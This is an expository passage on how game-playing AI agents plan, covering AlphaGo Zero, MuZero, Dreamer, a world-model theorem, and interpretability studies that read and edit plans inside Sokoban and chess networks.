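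The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-play player overtook it within the first 24 hours and ended up much stronger, despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves. In the 2016 work, small gains in predicting human moves had accompanied large gains in strength among networks that all learned from humans. This relationship did not carry over to a network that learned from game results.

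It is less clear which network better predicted the winners of the professional games. The main text says the human-trained network did, but a table in the same paper lists a larger error for it, 0.207 against 0.177 for the self-play network.

After three hours of training, the self-play network played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. It went on to rediscover several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human players learn about almost immediately, only much later in training.

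The comparison keeps the architecture fixed, but much else differs. The self-play run generated 4.9 million games, about 30 times as many as the KGS collection used for the first AlphaGo. It used 1,600 simulations per move, and its training targets included the search's preferences among all the moves, while a human record shows only the move played. The human games also came from amateurs. The experiment therefore shows that a cycle of search, self-play and game results beat copying a particular set of human games. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from reward alone, or how well training on the same number of stronger human games would have worked.

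After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with 4 specialised processors, while the older version used 48 spread over many machines. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games and it kept the older program's hand-designed inputs and rollouts. Human data was therefore not necessary to reach this level. It is harder to say whether human data held Master back, because the two programs also differed in their inputs and use of rollouts.

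### Ratings with and without search

Silver and colleagues also tested the larger network without search, so that it played its most probable move. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
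| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Removing the search lowers the program's Elo rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap implies that the full program would win more than 100,000 games for each one it lost to the network alone. No tournament could confirm those odds, but the gap is clearly enormous.

The 2016 paper gives Fan Hui's rating as 2,908, and the World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. Humans and programs mostly play in separate pools, so their ratings are only roughly comparable. By these ratings, the network without search was roughly as strong as Fan Hui, a European champion, and well below Ke Jie, while the full program was about 1,500 points above Ke Jie. The program's superhuman play therefore depended on decision-time planning by a hand-written search program.

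It would be a mistake to read the ratings as shares, with 3,055 points of learned skill and 2,130 of planning. Tests on the first AlphaGo show why:

| Version of the 2016 program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts, no neural networks | 1,457 |
| Search with rollouts and the policy network | 2,416 |
| Search with rollouts and both networks | 2,890 |

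The policy network and the search were about equally strong by themselves, and each was far weaker than the combination. The policy network lets the search skip thousands of pointless moves, and the search corrects errors in the network's choices. The two contributions are even harder to separate in AlphaGo Zero, because its network reached a 3,055 Elo rating without search by learning to imitate earlier searches. That rating also leaves out the network's value estimates, since it was measured by always playing the most probable move.

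The search also depends on speed. In 2016, Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its predictions over eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. It won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when choosing moves directly, but only 5% when used inside the search, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long and the program could examine far fewer continuations in the time allowed.

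### Copying a chess engine's evaluations

If a network can learn what a search finds, a large enough one might not need to search during play. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, using supervised learning and no self-play. They took 530 million positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position. This produced 15 billion labels, which would take a single computer 8,864 days (about 24 years) of nonstop work. Transformers with up to 270 million parameters then learned to predict these values. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without any explicit search.

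The largest networks reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against humans on the website Lichess. They also solved puzzles with difficulty ratings up to 2867. They played well in positions they had not trained on, so they can't have been recalling stored answers. Evidently, much of what a planner works out can be compressed into a network that evaluates a position in one pass.

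The record of an ordinary human game contains one move per position, usually a reasonable one, whereas Stockfish's labels give a value for each of about 28 moves per position, including terrible ones. The network thus learns how bad each mistake is, which it would not learn by only imitating an expert.

Even so, the copy did not match Stockfish, and some of its weaknesses follow from its design. A network that receives only the current position has no record of earlier moves, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. When almost every move wins, a network that only predicts the chance of winning also gives them nearly equal scores, and it can drift between winning positions without finishing the game, whereas a program that searches can look for the checkmate itself.

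The larger limitation is that the approach needed an existing planner. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a separate effort to build strong chess networks, characterises the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm rather than optimising for playing strength. Stockfish did the planning in advance, and the network learned to generalise Stockfish's results to positions it had not evaluated. AlphaGo Zero also distils search into a network, but it then searches again with the improved network, so the search it learns from gets stronger, while Stockfish stayed the same. A playing-strength rating also can't show whether a network without a search program has learned to look ahead internally.

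### What the designers supplied

DeepMind soon applied the same method to other games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours of training for each, and defeated a champion program in all three. It was given only the rules of each game. The training method transfers between games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

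AlphaGo Zero's "no knowledge except the rules" still included a lot. Silver and colleagues list the legal moves in every position, the exact result of each move, a way to score finished games, a network layout that matches the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing important. People also chose its only goal, winning at Go. A win by half a point and a win by fifty both earned a reward of +1, so training did not favor larger margins.

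The win signal is also unusually good: it is available as soon as the game ends, takes no extra work to obtain, and is never wrong. A company's strategy or a medical treatment may take years to produce a result, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. Without a dependable result at the end of each attempt, there would be no reliable way to correct the value estimates.

The rules of Go also act as a perfect simulator, which can start from any chosen position and predict the effect of every move without error. AlphaGo Zero ran roughly a trillion simulations during its three days of training, at about 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move. A robot that drops a glass can't return to the moment before and try a different grip. When nobody can write down the rules, a planner needs another way to predict what its actions will do. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned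 to make these predictions from experience.

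## MuZero and planning with a learned model

MuZero keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the rules inside it with a learned model that predicts the effect of each imagined move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) tested MuZero on board games and Atari 2600 video games. The environment still supplies the legal moves in the real position, though not in imagined ones, and people wrote the search procedure.

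### Three learned functions

The model has three parts, all neural networks:

1. The representation function converts recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of an Atari game, into a hidden state, an array of numbers that stands in for the screen during planning.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward for that action.
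3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, much like AlphaGo Zero's network.

To evaluate "left, then fire", the program applies the representation function once, the dynamics function twice, and the prediction function to the resulting state. Suppose the predicted rewards are 0 and 10 and the predicted value of the final state is 50. With the discount of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari, the estimated return is $0 + 0.997 \times 10 + 0.997^2 \times 50 \approx 59.7$. The tree search averages this estimate into the values along the path, as in AlphaGo Zero.

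For training, the program takes a recorded stretch of play and runs the model through the same actions for five steps, without giving it the new screens. At each step, three predictions have a target:

- The reward should match the reward the game gave.
- The value should match the final result in a board game. In Atari, it should match the discounted rewards of the next few steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows them.
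- The move probabilities should match the search's visit shares, as in AlphaGo Zero.

Training uses the errors to adjust all three functions together. The hidden state has no training target of its own, so it can take any form that leads to good predictions.

A planner does not need to predict the next image because it compares courses of action by their returns. Two models that give the same rewards and values for every course of action lead to the same choice, even if one cannot reproduce the screen. Researchers call such models value-equivalent. They also have far less to predict. An Atari screen in MuZero's format contains $96 \times 96 \times 3 = 27{,}648$ numbers, many of which describe scenery that does not affect the score. In Ms. Pacman, which has eight possible actions, MuZero predicts eight probabilities, a value and a reward.

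A model trained this way is specific to one reward. If the designer later wanted the agent to visit a particular corner of the maze, the hidden state might not keep track of that corner, because nothing in training ensured that it would.

### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a somewhat smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari games, counting human testers' level as 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which was model-free. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames and R2D2 on 37.5 billion.

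A second version reran the search on old recordings with the newest network, which gave it better training targets without new play. It reached a median of 731% from 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed. The best earlier agent with that much data had reached 431%.

These were records in 2019. The original MuZero predicts a single outcome for each action, so it can't represent chance. It also wasn't designed for games with hidden information, such as poker. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists later variants for random environments, more complex sets of actions and learning from fixed recordings.

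### Removing the search from different parts of the system

When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained Go program up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, its play improved as much as that of a program searching with the real rules. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. The agent also played well with no real search, taking its moves straight from the policy network, which had apparently learned much of what earlier searches found.

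Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) examined this more systematically in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. MuZero uses search to choose actions during training, to compute the targets its policy learns from, and to choose actions after training. The researchers switched these uses on and off in eight tasks, with ten training runs each. The tasks included Ms. Pacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, and controlling three simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full system.

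| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (targets come from one step of lookahead) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training, when search gave the policy network better moves and better games to learn from. Planning at decision time added about 10 points to the finished agent's performance. This planning mattered much more in 9-by-9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

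Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular environments, including some that seem to require reasoning, may not fully test an agent's ability to reason in sophisticated ways.

In another experiment on planning, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pacman game had to play in unfamiliar mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have achieved by training on the new mazes.

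Even with a perfect simulator, performance collapsed when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions evenly. The policy network normally steers the search away from moves the agent rarely makes. Breadth-first search evaluated those moves too, and the value function judged them poorly because it had learned little about them.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar actions

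Hamrick's simulator tests suggest that the world model isn't the only weak part. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model separately in three games. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Atari's Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave.

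The model's predictions for the agent's usual behaviour were nearly perfect over a few steps and got worse over longer stretches, up to the ten steps tested (five in Breakout). He and colleagues then checked every possible action sequence of a fixed length, such as all 256 eight-step sequences in Cart Pole, which has two actions. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits what planning can discover, because a search can't find a better policy if the model predicts that policy will do badly.

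He et al. tested the learned model without guidance from the policy and value networks. They made the search treat all actions as equally promising and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked to some extent but did much worse than the same search using the real game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When the policy network guided the search again, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

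A search that maximizes predicted return tends to favor actions whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose the model correctly predicts a return of 5 for a familiar course of action, but predicts 7 for an unfamiliar one whose true return is 1. An unguided search chooses the unfamiliar one. The policy network gives unfamiliar actions a low probability, which keeps the search where the model is accurate. He et al. speculate that MuZero may succeed less because planning finds new policies than because the model helps represent values and policies.

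Their test is harsher than the conditions MuZero normally operates in. With its value network in place, the full system did substantially better with planning than without it throughout training. The strong Go result is consistent with their findings, because a policy and a value network also guided that search and kept it mostly among sensible moves. MuZero meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning, and its model is learned. The evidence suggests that its planning refines what the agent already tends to do, and gives little reason to expect good plans in situations far from its experience.

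### Dreamer and learning from imagined experience

Dreamer, another line of agents, learns from experience simulated by its world model, as Dyna-Q does in its maze, but with neural networks in place of a table of remembered moves. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes Dreamer's two-part training method. The world model learns from recorded play to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The policy and value networks then learn entirely from imagined sequences, which start from recorded situations and continue with the policy's own actions and the model's predictions. When Dreamer acts, the policy network picks the action directly, without planning at decision time.

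Dreamer's model must also reconstruct the image from its hidden state. Schrittwieser and colleagues object that this kind of training uses up most of a model's capacity on potentially irrelevant detail. Work by He and colleagues suggests that the richer training signal may help a model generalise when data are scarce. Hamrick and colleagues added reconstruction of observations to MuZero's training. The model became slightly more accurate, but the pattern of their results did not change.

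*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that the third version, DreamerV3, also includes a random component in its hidden state. The same action can therefore lead to different imagined futures, which the original MuZero does not allow.

DreamerV3 became known for collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to mine stone and then iron, and finally dig for a diamond, so acting at random will almost never succeed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, published in *Nature* in 2025) presents DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to do this from scratch, without human examples. The same settings worked across more than 150 tasks. However, according to *TransDreamerV3* (2025), the agent solves the diamond task only occasionally, possibly because its model has poor long-term memory.

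Dreamer 4 (September 2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned a world model from recordings and practised inside that model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 substantially outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent trained on recordings, using a hundredth of the data. It also did better than agents that only copied the recorded actions, even when those agents used the world model's internal representations.

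Unlike an agent trained only by imitation, Dreamer 4 can practise recovering from its own mistakes inside its model, without an expert to label the new situations. But those recoveries are only as good as the model's predictions, and training includes no play in the real game that could correct them.

### A theorem about general agents

MuZero and Dreamer have world models because their designers built them in. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model, whatever its design or training. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need a world model because an agent can always consult the world itself.

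The proof needs a strict definition of "world model", because researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that they apply it to everything from learned simulators to systems that generate observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

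They make these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the full state, has at least two actions, and always does the same thing in the same circumstances.
- Someone can give the agent goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences.
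- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

In the proof, an observer recovers the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time, and the observer wants to learn this figure from the agent's behaviour. The observer sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first and then have the lamp light at most $k$ times in ten presses, or step right first and have it light more than $k$ times. The agent's first step shows which outcome it is betting on.

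With $k = 6$, "more than six" has a 65% chance and "at most six" a 35% chance, so a competent agent steps right. With $k = 7$, "at most seven" has a 62% chance, so the agent steps left. From the switch at 7, the observer can infer that the probability is near 0.7 (the exact formula gives 0.65). An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must switch at the same point, because the worse bet's chance of winning is well below 90% of the better one's. With 100 presses, the estimate from an optimal agent's switch is 0.695. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

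If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal of ten presses has 21 sub-goals, and with $\delta = 0.1$ the error for the lamp is at most 0.15. For 100 presses, which make 201 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.05. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Even so, a competent agent might treat a rare event as impossible, because for a probability of 0.001 the bound at 201 sub-goals is about 0.003.

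The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal in the next step, but not how likely. If one button works 20% of the time and another 10%, it presses the first, and it would do the same at 90% and 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect one-step behaviour puts no limits on the underlying probabilities. In an environment where all actions have identical effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are.

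The experiment tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model emerges in an agent built without one.

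*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to partially observed environments. The extended theorem also requires success at fewer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to MuZero because MuZero is trained to maximize a single reward in each game. Its model can ignore everything irrelevant to that reward and be unreliable for actions MuZero rarely takes. An agent that must be ready for many different goals can't rely on such a limited model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, but designers don't necessarily have to build a model in. A network trained without one could learn the same information on its own, and under the theorem it must do so if it becomes general enough.

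The theorem also does not show that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular. An observer can extract transition probabilities from thousands of the agent's choices even if the agent never compares courses of action before acting.

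## Sokoban and chess networks that look ahead without a built-in planner

AlphaGo and MuZero plan using a search procedure that people gave them. A network trained by model-free reinforcement learning has no built-in search procedure, but it can still learn to plan rather than only store reactions to familiar situations, like those in the corridor agent's table. Researchers have tested this most closely in the puzzle game Sokoban, where they read plans out of a network's memory, altered them, and watched the agent follow the altered plans.

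### Why a push in Sokoban needs foresight

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes make the puzzle unsolvable. Here is a small level with one box and walls around the edge. The player starts at A1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player | floor | floor | floor |
| 2 | floor | box | floor | floor |
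| 3 | floor | floor | wall | wall |
| 4 | floor | floor | floor | target |

The box has to travel two squares right and two squares down, so a first push in either direction brings it closer to the target. Pushing it down twice takes it to B4. The player can then walk through A3 to A4 and push it right twice, which solves the level in seven moves. Pushing it right twice first instead takes it to D2, where it is stuck because the player would have to stand inside the outer wall to push it left, or inside the wall at D3 to push it up.

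In the usual training setup, the agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The good route takes seven steps and earns $11 - 7 \times 0.1 = 10.3$. The push that ruins the level gets the same 0.1 step penalty as a good push, so the agent can't tell from the immediate reward that it has made a mistake.

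The training levels have four boxes and an 8-by-8-square area inside the outer walls. A program generated 900,000 of them, and researchers test agents on levels outside the training set, so memorising solutions doesn't help. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves all large levels quickly.

### A network that runs several times before each move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on these levels. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to every square and its neighbours. It is also recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory is laid out like the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a different "channel", which covers the whole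 board.

In the version that most later work uses, the three layers run three times before every move, and each run is called a "tick". The repeated runs let the network do a calculation with several steps, but no particular calculation is built into the design.

Training used a policy-gradient rule with a value function as the baseline. The agent had no simulator to consult and no search program, either during play or for producing training targets.

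| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a large convolutional network | 14% | 96% |
| I2A, which imagines sequences with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| VIN, which has a planning algorithm's structure | 12% | 56% |

DRC did better than the two networks with built-in structure for planning. But an ordinary ResNet reached 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how a network solves the levels.

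Guez and colleagues argued for judging planning by behaviour. If a network copied a planning program almost perfectly, they suggested, it would be odd to deny that it plans just because its inner workings are different. They proposed three signs of planning and found all of them in DRC: coping with new situations, learning from relatively little data, and making good use of extra time to think.

The third is the most informative, because a table of stored reactions gives the same answer however long it runs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and studied how it used extra time. They gave it "thinking steps", in which the network sees the same board again and its chosen move has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%, though the rate dropped slightly with more than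 16. The gain was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the agent without extra time put that box on a target about four steps too early.

The agent also sometimes gained time by walking in loops back to where it started, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Its internal plan, read out by a method described below, changed 60% faster during these loops than at other times. The researchers then trained an agent that could also stand still for a slightly smaller penalty. It replaced some of the walking with standing but spent the same number of steps in loops, so the loops were evidently useful because of the delay.

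This is good evidence that the network computes something over time that helps it avoid early mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the network is planning. A set of rules of thumb that needs several passes to reach an answer would also benefit from a delay.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues, whose three conditions for planning this report uses, looked inside a DRC agent for the plans themselves. They guessed that the network would plan square by square, and defined two concepts for each square of the board:

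- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

In the small level above, when the agent is about to take the good route, the box labels are "down" at B2 and B3, "right" at B4 and C4, and "never" everywhere else. The labels describe what happens later in the level, so the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished it.

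They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the labels from the network's memory. The main probe for a square takes as input only the 32 numbers stored for that square in one layer. With five possible labels, it has $32 \times 5 = 160$ weights, too few for the probe to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 levels and tested them on data from 1,000 others.

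Most squares are never used again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, a score that gives each of the five labels equal weight. In all three layers, probes given the network's memory did far better than baseline probes given the board instead. Adding the neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped the baseline probes considerably but the memory probes very little, so the information about a square's future is stored at that square.

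The baseline is fairly weak, since a 160-weight classifier can't extract much from a raw board. Beating it shows that the network has computed something about the future, but this information could be a by-product that predicts the network's moves without causing them.

Bush and colleagues next decoded the labels at every tick and drew them as arrows. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over time, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several could grow in the same tick. Routes also changed when they had a flaw. In one level, the first decoded route pushed a box down a short corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a free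 target.

The decoded plans contain mistakes, more often in the agent's walking than in the box routes. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the plans improved, with the decoded labels matching its later behaviour more and more closely.

The network formed routes even in levels with no player on the board, where no action was possible, though in some of these levels the plan later faded. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the route changed. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan only sometimes changed. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching. Dyna-Q also missed a new shortcut, but this network received the new board as input.

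A corridor test links the ticks to behaviour. Each level has a box next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target first blocks the corridor. If a route has to extend backward from the far end before it can affect the first push, longer corridors should need more time. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half the levels with a corridor of length 2, two steps with length 10 and three with length 14. Stored reactions to the corridor's mouth would not obviously produce that pattern.

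### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

The remaining condition is that plans influence action. Bush and colleagues tested it by writing a different plan into the network's memory. For each label $k$, a trained probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, which points in the direction that the memory takes when a square has that label. Adding this list to the memory $g$ at square $(x,y)$ should make the network treat the square as having label $k$:

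$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set came from 25 designs, rotated and reflected. In every level, they added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. A trial counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They compared the trained weights with random ones of similar size.

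| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained | Agent's path, random | Box's path, trained | Box's path, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result at the third layer is cleaner than the 98.8% result because random weights almost never worked for boxes at that layer. Random weights steered the agent's path in 27.8% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets of weights, so at least one set must have worked more than half the time.

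On ordinary hard levels, the difference between the two concepts is much larger. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that changing the box label altered the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, while changing the agent label did so in only 7.1%. Many of the failed box changes would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the safe alternatives worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. In most cases, when they stopped interfering, the network formed a better plan and followed it.

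So the network seems to plan mainly where the boxes will go, and to work out the agent's path from that. Bush and colleagues suspected the same from the mistakes in the decoded plans.

Among copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training, those with clearer plans in memory also gained more from thinking steps. Together with the interventions, this suggests that the network uses the decoded routes rather than producing them as a by-product.

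### How a route grows and dies

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights directly. They found they didn't need probes, because individual channels already hold parts of the plan. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right from there. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 carry plan information. Some cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes that will happen from the same square at different times.

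To check this, the researchers erased what the 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they erased 37 random plan channels.

The kernels extend the routes from square to square. When the box-right channel is high at one square, a kernel raises it at the next square to the right, where the box would land. Another kernel extends routes backward from the target. Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These kernels are weaker, so a route tends to run straight until it is blocked.

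Walls put negative values into these channels. The same kernels that extend a route also spread these negative values along it, which erases routes that lead nowhere. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The table shows how these parts fit together on the small level, in an idealised version where each round extends a route by one square.

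| Round | Route that starts down | Route that starts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Down" at B2 from the box, "right" at C4 from the target | "Right" at B2 from the box |
| 1 | "Down" at B3 and "right" at B4, so the two ends meet | "Right" at C2 |
| 2 | The complete route keeps its positive values | "Right" and "down" at D2 both hit walls and turn negative |
| 3 | No change | The negative value spreads to "right" at C2 |
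| 4 | "Down" wins at B2 | The negative value reaches "right" at B2 |

Another push down from B4 would also hit a wall, but the target already supports "right" at B4, so the network keeps that route. In the real network, the complete route might suppress its rival before the negative values arrive. Either way, the network rejects the bad first push because of a wall two squares further on, before the agent has touched the box.

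Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether negative values erase planned routes by making those values positive. On one 20-by-20 level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. They repeated the change in cases from 512 levels where a negative value appeared next to a route just before the route collapsed. The change prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases when made in the channels for later steps, but in only 48.9% when made in the channels for the next few steps, possibly because negative values there have other uses, such as resolving conflicts between directions.

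The kernels contain part of a world model that nobody built in, since they encode where a box ends up after each push. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't cover this agent because it has only one task.

### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, "with low confidence", that DRC doesn't search in the full sense of generating several plans, predicting the value of each and picking the best. They looked for a stored value for each plan and found none. The benefit of thinking steps also didn't correlate with how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needs to solve the same level.

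In the 2025 work, researchers found that the network can represent two candidate routes at once, and that the stronger one suppresses the other. When they removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

But the network compares routes crudely. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two half-built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long in total and one 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. Apparently the network usually takes short routes because they usually connect first, not because it measures their length.

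The reward, by contrast, subtracts 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe the network as a harmless example of a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal reasoning. They argue that its channels act as a learned value function that differs from the reward it was trained on. This uses the term loosely, because they found a procedure for connecting boxes to targets, with a bias that hardly matters on normal levels, and its "goal" can't be separated from the way the routes grow.

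The agent meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning. Without any outside search program, it forms routes, drops those that hit a wall or conflict with another box's route, and acts on those that remain. It evaluates a route mostly by checking that it works, which is much less than MuZero does when it estimates the future reward of each line of play.

### Future moves inside a chess network

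Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network processes each position once and reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. They wanted to know whether it looks ahead or only recognises patterns. Ruoss and colleagues' ratings had not settled that question for a similar network.

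Leela's network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't, since those are most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

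If Leela considers the rook move before choosing the knight move, it should store information about the rook move, probably at h4. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that changed Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both positions and copied its activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one.

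Copying the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower the probability from 50% to about 37%.

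They also found a route the information takes. Transformers pass information between positions through components called attention heads. One head in a late layer often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that connection to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all 4,095 other connections in the head. A probe could also read the best third move from the network with 92% accuracy.

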